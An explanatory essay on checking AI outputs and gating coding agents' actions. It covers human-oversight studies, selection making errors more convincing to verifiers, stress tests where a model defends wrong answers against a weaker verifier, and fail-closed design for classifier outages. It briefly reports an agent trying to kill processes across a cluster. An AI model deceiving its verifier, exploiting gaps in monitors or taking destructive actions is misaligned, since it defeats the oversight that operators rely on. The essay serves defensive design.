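People checking a model's work also feel a pull toward accepting its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They read each answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and gave a probability for each option. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

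The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of recruits, the guided group did significantly worse, but the second wave showed no difference. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

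GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have done at least as well as either group without catching any mistakes. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, the model alone scored 75% and people who could question it freely scored 69%. People scored 73% when shown the model's arguments for both options, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

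Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Finding no contradictions is a reasonable basis for some increase in confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise the probability to 79%. It is a mistake to treat a search as strong confirmation when it would probably have missed an error.

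Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot outscored both people working alone and the chatbot alone. On general knowledge questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and most often when they exchanged none. This suggests that many answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

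Accepting the model's answer whenever the person doesn't know their own can look like good oversight. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the rest right, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 75%, or 82.5%, even if the person never finds a flaw in an unfamiliar argument. On questions entirely beyond the person, the pair does no better than the model alone.

The null results cover simple kinds of help, older models and mostly non-expert judges, so they don't show that more elaborate methods, such as a multi-round debate between two models, would fail. The results also provide a baseline for those methods to beat, which is accepting every answer the model gives.

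### How selection favours convincing errors

If a program keeps the answers the verifier accepts, the generator's mistakes become more convincing, even without any intent to deceive.

The simplest case is a program that requests new answers until the verifier accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that, with unlimited attempts, the share of correct final answers approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. For the verifier with a 20% miss rate in the earlier 20-step example, that limit is 97.7%, and more attempts can't raise it. The other 2.3% of accepted answers are wrong, and they disproportionately contain the kinds of errors this verifier misses.

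Training can go further, because it changes what the generator writes. Imagine a generator whose answers are 70% right, 28% obviously wrong and 2% convincingly wrong. The verifier accepts 80% of the right answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 95% of the convincing ones. Suppose each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often it passes. With these invented figures:

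| Rounds of training | Answers that are wrong | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 61% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 81% |
| 10 | 14% | 82% |
| 20 | 47% | 87% |

Training first removes the obvious errors, which improves the generator. Then convincing errors become more common because the verifier accepts them more often than it accepts correct answers. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that rate would mistakenly think the generator was improving the whole time.

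The example assumes that the verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than right ones. If it accepted right answers at the same 95% rate, errors would instead level off at about 2.8%. It's unclear whether the lenient verifiers described above fit this assumption, because an average miss rate doesn't show whether any particular kind of error passes nearly every time.

Evidence from trained models is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones, using seven models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. Larger models and models with more training after the initial stage were much more accurate, but their errors were no easier to detect, and sometimes harder. Selection could cause this, but so could question difficulty, since a better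 model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions.

Developers can instead train a model to produce solutions that a weaker verifier can check, in a setup called a *prover–verifier game*. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, which found that this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. The verifier's remaining weaknesses still matter because they determine what the generator is rewarded for.

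### A limit for every strategy

If selection makes a verifier's rare misses common, its average miss rate no longer describes its performance. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues therefore uses a stricter standard, called *soundness*, which requires the probability of accepting any given false claim to stay below a chosen level δ, whatever strategy the answering model uses.

The paper's example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement a conflict-free schedule must meet, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding it. A persuasive argument from the model can't change which requirement was drawn or what the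 records contain.

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. If a false claim passes a check with probability at most *q*, each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q*, and a failure sets it to zero and ends the review. The organiser accepts once the score reaches 1/δ.

For a false claim, the expected score after a check is at most *q* × (1/*q*) times the score before it, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score that can't be negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising from 1 to 20. Setting δ at 5% therefore limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

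This guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a person who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, *q* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991, and the score takes 332 passes in a row to reach 20. A better check greatly reduces this number. For example, multiplying by a random vector tests a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers) and exposes a wrong one at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, five such checks bring the limit down to about 3%.

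The guarantee also depends on people checking reliably even when the model's replies make that harder, which nobody has yet tested with human participants. A language model could replace the person only if someone could bound its chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the answering model used.

In stress tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't know about this instruction and questioned Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

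These tests don't check the theorem, because Haiku ran no prescribed checks and kept no score. Its instructions in *Trust but Verify* (2026) were to accept reasoning that is "logically sound and internally consistent" and to challenge the most suspicious claim. A fluent wrong argument can easily be consistent, as the strong models' wrong solutions usually were in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

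Honest mistakes passed more often than deliberate ones. When Sonnet answered the same science questions without being told to mislead, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (15%) unchanged. Sonnet found those questions hard, whereas the stress tests also included easy ones, so the rates aren't directly comparable. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, distinguished right from wrong better, with Gemini accepting 37% of the wrong first answers and 73% of the right ones.

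### What the remedies cost

*Hiding the explanation* from the verifier is the simplest remedy. Claude Code partly does this by withholding the agent's messages from its classifier. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges who didn't see step-by-step reasoning caught about 14 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also rejected about 12 more of every 100 right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, hiding the reasoning would block about 14 more wrong answers and about 104 more correct ones per 1,000 answers.

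Sometimes the verifier has to check the explanation itself, as with a mathematical proof, which can't be judged without its steps. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad problems whose verifier checks each proof step by step and lists every fault. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate reviews. Its developers report that the verifier rarely misses critical errors, though this is their own impression. Five full reviews would also be slow for approving a shell command.

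A verifier that solves the problem first has its own answer to compare with the one it is checking. Cai and colleagues tested this on ten judges facing persuasive arguments, and it raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13%. An instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of 1.0 for another.

A verifier that first solves the problem itself may get it wrong and reject a right answer, as with the coloured balls. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. A verifier that solves the problem first loses part of that advantage. Many tasks for agents also have no single solution to compare with, which is why the method of Andrade and colleagues requires only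 a description of success.

In *ODSA* (2026), the verifier sees the problem and the final answer without the working, and is told to assume that the answer is wrong. It first tries to refute the answer by putting it back into the problem and testing extreme cases, and solves the problem itself only if it can't refute the answer. The answer of 45 km/h fails when put back into the problem, because the 120 km drive would take 2 hours 40 minutes at that speed, but the two legs take 3 hours. Telling a verifier to assume an error may lead it to invent one, so a team would also need to measure false rejections.

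Demanding checkable evidence changes the information a verifier can use. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that adding relevant outside information to an explanation helped readers find errors, but rewording it or adding honest statements of confidence didn't. However, a strict demand for evidence also leads a verifier to reject true claims that come without any. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small models decided which claims another model should learn. They rarely accepted a false claim, but they rejected every true claim that came without a source, and the weaker one also rejected a third of the true claims that had one.

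*Asking narrower questions* makes a faulty part harder to miss in a persuasive answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one call to propose specific errors in a solution and another to check whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This requires extra calls and can catch only errors that the first call proposes. Like any added check, it can also reject good solutions.

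For a verifier that approves or blocks commands, Anthropic's newer consent rule already amounts to a narrower question. A verifier asked "Is this deletion acceptable?" can count a general request to clean up as consent, but if it is asked "Which of the user's words name these remote branches?", it can look for the answer in the conversation.

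## Why should a missing verdict count as a refusal?

All of these remedies work only if the verifier returns a verdict. When it doesn't, the usual advice is to hold the action, for reasons that date back to the 1960s.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives eight principles for designing systems that control access to data. One of them, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is *fail-safe defaults*, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. The system denies access by default and grants it only when a stated condition holds. The term has the opposite meaning for door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut.

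They had two main reasons. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and the default will apply to those. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should get in, so someone notices quickly. If the mechanism instead identifies whom to refuse, a fault tends to let people in, and nobody may notice in normal use. For example, if Claude Code blocked every command whose check couldn't start, a developer would probably find a mistyped script path the same day. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduced the passage for a university course on computer security.

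The same idea appears in today's security catalogues. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. For example, a network switch whose address table is full may start sending all traffic to every connected machine, where an eavesdropper can read it. MITRE says the usual reason for such designs is to "fail functional" and reduce administration and support costs. At the least, they give administrators a false sense of security. GCVE's *CWE-636 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists 129 vulnerabilities under this entry, but that count is a poor guide to how common the weakness is, because MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design faults publicly.

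The US standards agency's catalogue of security controls (NIST, 2025, release 5.2.0) includes the principle that neither a failure nor the recovery from it should violate the security policy, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(24) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles*. Another control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, lets the organisation choose which state a system fails to, and its guidance mentions injury and property damage as well as lost data. For a machine that works near people, the state it chooses may not be the one that refuses every command.

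### The argument for holding the action

For a model verifier, the argument has three premises:

1. The gate exists because some actions are harmful and hard to reverse.
2. A missing verdict is no evidence that this action is safe.
3. Waiting usually costs less than the harm.

So the program should hold the action until it gets a verdict from the verifier or a person.

The first premise is true of the gate as a whole but not of most actions that reach it. OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in the company's snapshot, so a random outage would mostly hold up requests that the reviewer would have approved. The premise is strongest for a narrow gate that reviews only actions such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. For example, a deletion held today can still run tomorrow, but nobody may be able to reverse it once it has run. But waiting can also do permanent damage,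 for instance if the held action is a backup and the disk fails overnight.

The second premise is right, but a missing verdict is no evidence of danger either. In the earlier invented example, 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. If outages occur at random, an action without a verdict still has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the same as before review. An acceptance from a verifier that misses 10% of dangerous actions and accepts nearly all harmless ones would have lowered that chance about tenfold, to about 0.01%, and the program loses that reduction in an outage.

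A missing verdict matters much less when the verifier is poor. If a verifier misses 83% of wrong items and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones, its acceptance would lower the chance of danger only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. Delaying work to wait for that verdict has little benefit, though asking a person may still be worthwhile.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how large the harm and the delay are, and on how often dangerous actions coincide with outages.

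### How much does failing open let through?

Let *m* be the verifier's miss rate when it is working, and *d* the share of dangerous actions that arrive during an outage. A system that fails open lets through all of the dangerous actions in the outage and the usual share of the rest:

share of dangerous actions let through = *d* + (1 − *d*)·*m*

If the system fails closed and nobody later approves a dangerous action by mistake, the share of dangerous actions that get through is (1 − *d*)·*m*, where *d* is the fraction of time the verifier is down and *m* is the fraction of dangerous actions it misses when it is running. If the verifier misses 10% and is down 0.5% of the time, that share is 9.95%.

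| Dangerous actions that arrive during an outage | Let through, failing open | Let through, failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (outages are random) | 10.45% | 9.95% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 37% | 7% |

When outages are random, failing closed is barely safer than failing open. Reducing the verifier's miss rate from 10% to 9% would help about twice as much as switching to failing closed. In the bottom row, the verifier is still down only 0.5% of the time, but failing open lets through more than five times as many dangerous actions as failing closed. Failing closed therefore matters mostly when outages coincide with danger.

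Heavy load can make a verifier unavailable. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, has checks called *admission webhooks*. Before the cluster accepts certain changes, its API server sends the request to the webhook, a separate program that replies whether the change is allowed. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes what can happen when several machines or a whole zone go down. The cluster marks the affected programs as not ready, so that traffic goes elsewhere. Each of those updates may trigger a webhook, and enough of them may cause it to time out. The check is then most likely to fail during an emergency. A verifier for coding agents could face the same problem if hundreds of agents started work at once in response to a large incident.

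A very long session may also cause a missing verdict, because the record the verifier has to read can grow past its input limit or take too long to process. Long sessions also give an agent more chances to stray from the request. Claude's attempt to kill processes across two thousand pods came during a long session, although one case doesn't establish a pattern.

Finally, if actions can proceed without a verdict, anyone who would gain from an unchecked action benefits when the verifier is unavailable. For this reason, Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) treats failing closed as a defence against attackers.

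The 30% in the table is invented, and Anthropic and OpenAI's published miss rates don't include this share. A team choosing a policy has to guess the share or measure it on its own system.

Even random outages do more damage if nobody notices them. Suppose a system fails open and its verifier is down unnoticed for 30 days of the year, at times unrelated to when dangerous actions occur. If the verifier misses 10% of dangerous actions when it is working, the system lets through about 17% of them over the year. Had the system failed closed, someone would probably have fixed the verifier on the first day. A system that fails open could get much of the same benefit from an alarm that goes off whenever the verifier stops answering, if someone responds to it.

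### Comparing the loss with the delay

Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of delaying a harmless action. Running the action unchecked costs *p*·*L* on average, and holding it costs (1 − *p*)·*c*. The program should therefore hold the action when

*p*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*c*

or, equivalently, when *L* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *c*.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Hold it if the loss exceeds |
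|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times the cost of delay |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 6% | about 16 times |
| 50% | the cost of delay itself |

*p* should be the chance of harm among actions that get no verdict, which may differ from the average across all actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions sent for review are dangerous and the outage rate is 0.5%, 50 actions get no verdict. If outages are random, those 50 include 0.05 dangerous actions on average, so *p* is 0.1%. If 30% of the dangerous actions arrive during outages, the 50 include 3 of them, and *p* is 6%. The loss from a harmful action then has to be only about 16 times the loss from delay to justify a hold, rather than 999 times.

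Suppose that holding the command to delete remote branches delays the user by 10 minutes, and that deleting the wrong branches would destroy 40 hours of colleagues' work. The loss is 240 times the delay, so holding is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.4%. With a request as vague as "clean up old branches", the chance is easily higher than that. If the agent instead wants to run a code formatter, and undoing a bad result takes one minute, the same 10-minute delay is worthwhile only if the formatter is more than 91% likely to do harm, so the program should let the formatter run.

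This rule assumes that a hold always prevents the loss. But someone usually decides on a held action later, and that person may approve it by mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access a *prescript*. If the later decision stops only a share *k* of harmful actions, holding saves *k*·*p*·*L* instead of *p*·*L*. At *p* = 1% and *k* = 50%, holding is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 198 times the cost of delay. A team whose users approve everything in the queue gains almost nothing from the wait.

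The harm from delay also varies. It may be trivial for a five-minute outage, but substantial if the outage lasts a day and stops every agent in the company at once. This weakens the third premise for long outages, unless people can take over some of the decisions.

### When is it reasonable to fail open?

Failing open makes more sense for low-stakes actions that are easy to reverse. But the program can't use the verifier to identify these actions during an outage, so the designer has to identify them in advance with rules that don't need a model. Claude Code and Codex already do this when they let the agent edit files in the project folder without review, so a verifier outage doesn't affect those edits.

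Kubernetes lets administrators choose between the two policies for each webhook with a setting called `failurePolicy`, described in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The setting applies when the webhook returns an error or doesn't answer within the time limit, which is 10 seconds by default. With `Fail`, the API server rejects the request. With `Ignore`, it ignores the failure and continues processing the request. The server also counts rejections caused by errors separately from the webhook's own refusals, so an administrator can tell an outage from a strict policy.

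Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default changed from `Ignore` to `Fail` in the first stable version of the webhook settings, available since Kubernetes 1.16. A team that copied its old configuration into the new format without naming a policy would have switched from failing open to failing closed, perhaps without realising it. Naming the policy prevents an accidental switch.

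Some gates still fail open by design. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program a cluster runs, sets its webhooks to `Ignore` by default in version 2.13. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* explains that anyone can then still create or update resources when a webhook is unavailable, and that users who need every change checked must set `Fail`. In its 2022 advice, Kubernetes suggests that clusters with several webhooks have the critical ones fail closed and the less critical ones fail open.

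Failing open is also reasonable if another check follows. Kubernetes recommends that webhooks that change requests, for example by filling in a missing setting, fail open and that a separate check then examine the final result. If such a webhook is down, complete requests still get through, and the later check can reject incomplete ones. For coding agents, protecting branches on the server provides a similar later check. Adding a second model verifier on the same servers as the first doesn't provide similar protection, since one outage can stop both.

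New webhooks are another exception. Kubernetes advises administrators to begin with `Ignore` in a small test area, so that a badly configured webhook doesn't disrupt everything. The danger is that the trial setting stays in place after the team starts to rely on the gate.

Reusing the verifier's earlier acceptance of the same command is more tempting but riskier, because the command may now affect different things. A pattern that matched three abandoned branches yesterday may match a colleague's new branch today. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about remembering the result of an access check, because the program has to update that result whenever the authority behind it changes.

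### What if the gate blocks the repair?

Failing closed can also block the action that would end an emergency. This objection is stronger than the objection about delay, because holding the action causes the harm, which can keep growing until the action is released.

In Kubernetes, a webhook that fails closed can block its own restart. A webhook often runs inside the cluster it guards. If its machine fails, the cluster tries to start it on another machine, which requires a change to the cluster. If the webhook's rules cover that change, the API server calls the webhook, gets no response, and rejects the change, so the webhook stays down. Two webhooks that check each other can block each other's restart if both go down together.

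iximiuz Labs' *Kubelings*, a training course, breaks down an outage of this kind at the company Jetstack into four steps. The webhook becomes unreachable, the `Fail` policy makes the server reject every change the webhook covers, those changes include the ones needed for recovery, and so recovery can't begin. Every step looks reasonable by itself. The course's quickest fix is to switch the policy to `Ignore`, or to delete the webhook if it is broken and nobody owns it.

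Switching to `Ignore` gets the cluster running again, but every change the webhook covers then goes unchecked until someone switches it back. This could break NIST's principle that recovery shouldn't violate the security policy. A narrower remedy is to exempt some changes from the webhook in advance. Kubernetes recommends exempting the part of the cluster where the webhook runs, core system components, and the operations the cluster uses to respond to unavoidable incidents, such as redirecting traffic away from failed machines.

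*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar exception for robots that a language model controls. Its gate checks each proposed action with fixed rules instead of a second model, but the same problem arises when the gate fails. Ordinary actions fail closed, so the gate rejects them if a permission has expired, a field is missing, the information about the robot's state is stale or the checker hits an error. A small set of emergency actions may have permission in advance, for example stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

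A separate policy allows these actions only in narrowly defined situations. This restriction is necessary because a robot moving to a safe position could still hit someone standing in the way. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against letting the robot's controller run the model's raw command when the gate has crashed. They want every ordinary command to pass through the gate on its way from the model to the motors.

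A coding agent could have a similar list. During an outage, it might be allowed to pause, cancel a command it started, save its work and ask the user. Permission to stop any process would be far too broad, because stopping a process can be dangerous, as it was when Claude tried to kill processes on Anthropic's cluster.

Repairing the verifier usually takes broader powers than these, so it makes more sense to give the broader ones to particular people than to add them to the agent's list. In a Kubernetes example called "breakglass", an administrator gives certain users permission to bypass one webhook. The API server checks for that permission before it contacts the webhook, so the bypass works even when the webhook is down. The agent shouldn't have this permission, or it could approve its own actions whenever the verifier failed.

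With such exceptions, an outage still delays ordinary work, but it need not block its own repair. The exceptions are also new ways through the gate, and a careless one can let through more than the outage would have, so someone has to check them as closely as the gate's other rules.

### What if users switch the gate off?

Failing closed also annoys people. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If a verifier with that rate were down 0.5% of the time and failed closed, it would block about 0.9% of harmless actions, more than twice as many. Some users might respond by turning it off, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have already seen users bypass permission prompts.

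Failing closed can let through more dangerous actions overall if it leads users to switch the gate off. In the earlier figures, with a 10% miss rate and random outages, failing closed reduces the share of dangerous actions let through from 10.45% to 9.95%. With the gate off, all of a user's dangerous actions go through. Failing closed is therefore worse than failing open if it leads users who account for more than about 0.6% of dangerous actions to switch the gate off. If 30% of dangerous actions arrive during outages, this break-even point rises to about 32%.

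So the objection is strong when outages are random, and much weaker when they coincide with danger. But the calculation leaves out what the user knows. A user who has turned the gate off knows that nothing is checking the agent and may watch it more closely or give it less access, while a user whose gate has silently failed open doesn't know to do either.

A team can make failing closed less annoying without letting dangerous actions through unchecked. Retrying the verifier after a brief failure avoids some holds, and requiring verdicts for fewer actions avoids more. If only one action in ten needs a verdict, exempting the other nine by fixed rules cuts the number of holds in a random outage by 90%, while dangerous actions such as deleting remote branches still wait for a verdict.

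## How does a system fail closed when the verifier is down?

A gate fails closed if it runs an action only after the verifier accepts it. That rule protects the remote branches during an outage, but the program still has to get a verdict, and the right step depends on why it doesn't have one. Waiting a minute will probably be enough if the verifier is busy, but it won't help if the verifier's login has expired or the conversation is too long for it to read.

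### Kinds of no verdict

| What went wrong | How the program can tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is overloaded | The server returns an error code such as 429 or 529 | Wait and ask again, with a longer gap each time |
| The request times out | No reply arrives before a deadline | Ask again a few times, then check the network |
| The output is unreadable | A reply arrives but contains no valid verdict | Ask again once or twice, and keep the reply for debugging |
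| The input is too long | The server rejects it, or its length exceeds a known limit | Shorten the conversation or ask a person |
| The credentials have expired | The server returns error code 401 | Renew them and ask again once |
| The verifier can't decide | It gives a reply reserved for this case | Supply the missing fact or ask a person |

Unreadable output is the easiest verifier failure to overlook, because the request succeeded. The program has to check that the reply is exactly one of the verdicts it expects, and treat an empty or garbled reply as no verdict.

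Handling a verifier failure the wrong way can prolong it. Immediate retries add to the load on an overloaded server, and a request that is too long will fail every time it is retried. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code didn't renew an expired login when a classifier request failed, so auto mode denied every action it checked until something else renewed the login. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now renews the login and retries once.

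Retries work well for brief faults and badly for long ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of checks fail, half because of momentary faults and half because of hour-long outages. One retry after a few seconds gets a verdict for nearly all of the first half. The other half, 0.25% of all checks, will still have no verdict after several minutes of retrying, so the program needs somewhere to hold the actions waiting on them.

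Retrying works poorly when a verifier can't decide, because asking again makes a guess more likely. Suppose an unsure verifier has a 10% chance of accepting on each attempt and otherwise replies that it can't decide. A program that asks up to ten times and stops at the first decision will run the action about 65% of the time, even though the retries add no new information.

### What Claude Code does

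In May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* listed three ways in which auto mode's classifier could fail to give a verdict:

- *The model was overloaded.* Claude Code didn't run the action, and told the agent to wait briefly and try again.
- *The reply was unreadable.* Claude Code reported that it was blocking the action "for safety".
- *The conversation was too long for the classifier.* Claude Code asked the user to approve or deny the action, or ended the run if there was nobody to ask.

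File reads, searches and edits inside the project continued throughout, because they never needed a verdict.

The system went straight to a person only when the conversation was too long for the verifier. An overload or a garbled reply usually clears up on a later attempt, so a prompt would interrupt the user for something a retry can fix. Retrying doesn't help with an overlong conversation because it only gets longer, which was Anthropic's reason for ending unattended runs in that case.

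According to Anthropic's newer documentation, Claude Code now tries to shorten a long conversation itself and asks the user only if it can't. In an unattended run with no way to ask, it skips the action and continues.

A verdict based on a condensed conversation may be more permissive than one based on the full conversation, because condensing can leave out a restriction such as "don't push".

When the classifier model is unavailable, the error message now usually includes the cause: a rate limit, an overload, a server error, a timeout or a failed connection. Some causes look temporary but aren't. For example, if a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service and its account lacks permission to run the classifier model, every attempt fails until an administrator grants access.

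The newer documentation also covers a safety filter on Anthropic's servers that can refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action, but tells the agent that the block isn't a judgment about the action and to continue with other tasks. Retrying wouldn't help because the same conversation would trigger the filter again.

When Anthropic's servers do the reviewing, Claude Code denies any action that comes back without a verdict, including when the conversation is too long. None of the three original cases therefore leads directly to a prompt. Claude Code tells the agent whether one retry could help, and sometimes makes it wait first. After ten responses in a row with no verdict, Claude Code stops the agent's turn, or ends an unattended run with an error. Versions before 2.1.280 had no such limit, so an agent could keep trying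 throughout an outage.

Claude Code is less strict about reviewing a subagent's finished work. According to Anthropic, if the classifier is unavailable for that review, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The classifier must still review the main agent's next risky action, but the main agent has to decide whether to trust the report without the classifier's review.

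### Does Codex hold the action?

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs an action if the reviewer approves it, and Codex reports timeouts separately from denials. The documentation doesn't explicitly cover what happens to an action when its review times out.

Two posts on an independent blog about Codex disagree about what happens when a review times out. In *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, Vaughan (2026) writes that Codex denies the request if the review times out, ends in a server error or produces malformed output. ("Guardian" is the name for the reviewer in Codex's code.) Nine days later, in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, Vaughan (2026) gave a diagram in which a timed-out request goes to the user. The diagram may be simplified, because it also sends denials to the user, whereas OpenAI says the agent gets the denial and may look for a safer route first.

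In both versions, the action doesn't run unchecked. This fits OpenAI's description, in which the agent is told that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. That message would make little sense if the action had already run. Codex therefore very probably fails closed, but it's unclear whether the user gets a chance to approve the action.

Timeouts may also affect Codex's limit of 3 denials in a row. If a timeout resets the count, as other non-denials do, an agent could get two denials, a timeout and two more denials without reaching the limit. The separate limit on denials within 50 reviews would still stop it eventually, but it would be safer for timeouts to leave the count unchanged.

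### "Refused" and "not checked"

A refusal and a missing verdict both stop the action, but the system should report them differently because the agent should respond to them differently. After a refusal, the agent should find a safer route or ask the user. After a timeout, it can reasonably make the same request again later.

If the program reports a timeout as a refusal, the agent may replace a good command with a worse one, or tell the user that a policy forbids the task. If the program reports a refusal as a technical error, the agent is likely to retry the command, and the verifier may eventually accept it by mistake.

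Before version 2.1.225, when the safety filter refused the classifier's request, Claude Code gave the agent the same message as for a real block. It also counted the refusal towards the limits at which auto mode pauses, even though the classifier had not judged the action. Claude Code now gives the agent a separate message and leaves these refusals out of the count.

Logs that combine denials with outages are also misleading. In the earlier example of a verifier that is down 0.5% of the time, a log that recorded every blocked action as a denial would show a false rejection rate of 0.9% instead of 0.4%. A team might then make the verifier more lenient when the actual problem was a network fault.

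Claude Code's records of missing verdicts are still easy to overlook. Anthropic says that when the classifier's reply is unreadable or the safety filter refuses the classifier's request, the user gets no notification and the blocked action doesn't appear in the "Recently blocked" list. The user can still find the message in the session transcript.

A useful log entry would record why the verdict was missing, how many attempts were made, which verifier eventually answered and exactly what action it judged. Vaughan describes a record format in Codex that gives each review a stable identifier and links it to the tool call being reviewed. As of April 2026, OpenAI had defined the format but hadn't yet connected it to anything.

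### The gate as a state machine

A *state machine* is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Writing a gate this way lets developers check every path that leads to the action running.

```
PROPOSE   record the exact action, then go to CHECK

CHECK     ask the verifier
            accept                        -> RUN
            reject                        -> REFUSED
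            fixable fault, tries left     -> wait or fix it, then CHECK
            fixable fault, no tries left  -> BACKUP
            anything else                 -> HOLD

BACKUP    ask a second, tested verifier
            accept                        -> RUN
            reject                        -> REFUSED
            anything else                 -> HOLD

HOLD      show a person the action, marked "not checked"
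            approve                       -> RUN
            refuse                        -> REFUSED
            deadline passes, or nobody    -> EXPIRED

RUN       action unchanged since approval -> execute it once
            otherwise                     -> PROPOSE

REFUSED   don't run it; give the agent the reason
EXPIRED   don't run it; log it as never checked
```

The action can run only from the RUN state, which the system can enter only if a verifier accepts or a person approves. "Anything else" covers failures the designer didn't anticipate. EXPIRED has the same effect as a refusal but is logged differently.

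Small mistakes in the code can still make this design fail open.

*A default value can let an unverified action through.* Suppose the program stores the verdict in a field called `block`. Many languages make it easy to treat a missing field as false, so the program would allow the action if the verifier's reply lacked that field. If the field were called `approved`, the program would hold the action instead.

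*An exception handler can return "accept".* Programmers often wrap a call to another service in code that catches any error and carries on, so that a crash in a minor component doesn't stop the whole program. If that service is a verifier, carrying on after a crash means accepting the answer unchecked. The blogger finisky writes in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that Claude Code instead returns a decision to block when it can't read the classifier's reply, and gives the unreadable reply as the reason.

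*An outer time limit can override the retries.* A Claude Code hook might run a script that queries a verifier, retries for two minutes and blocks if no verdict comes. If Claude Code's time limit for the hook runs out first, the hook fails open by default on most systems. The script's time limit has to be shorter than the one set by the program that runs it.

*A backup verifier can be much weaker than the main one.* In the earlier example, 30% of dangerous actions arrive during outages and the main verifier misses 10% of those it checks. Holding every action during an outage lets through 7% of dangerous actions overall, and failing open lets through 37%. A backup that misses half of the dangerous actions it checks would let through 22% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%). Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the avoided delays would be, but a team that never measured the backup wouldn't know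 it had accepted the extra risk.

The program should also use the backup only when the first verifier gives no verdict. If it asks the backup after a refusal, a mistake by either verifier is enough to let a dangerous action through. Claude Code had a related problem with a check that companies can apply to the agent's model requests. Before version 2.1.239, when a company's policy denied a request, Claude Code could still send it to a fallback model. It no longer does, because the denial applies to the request's content, whichever model receives it.

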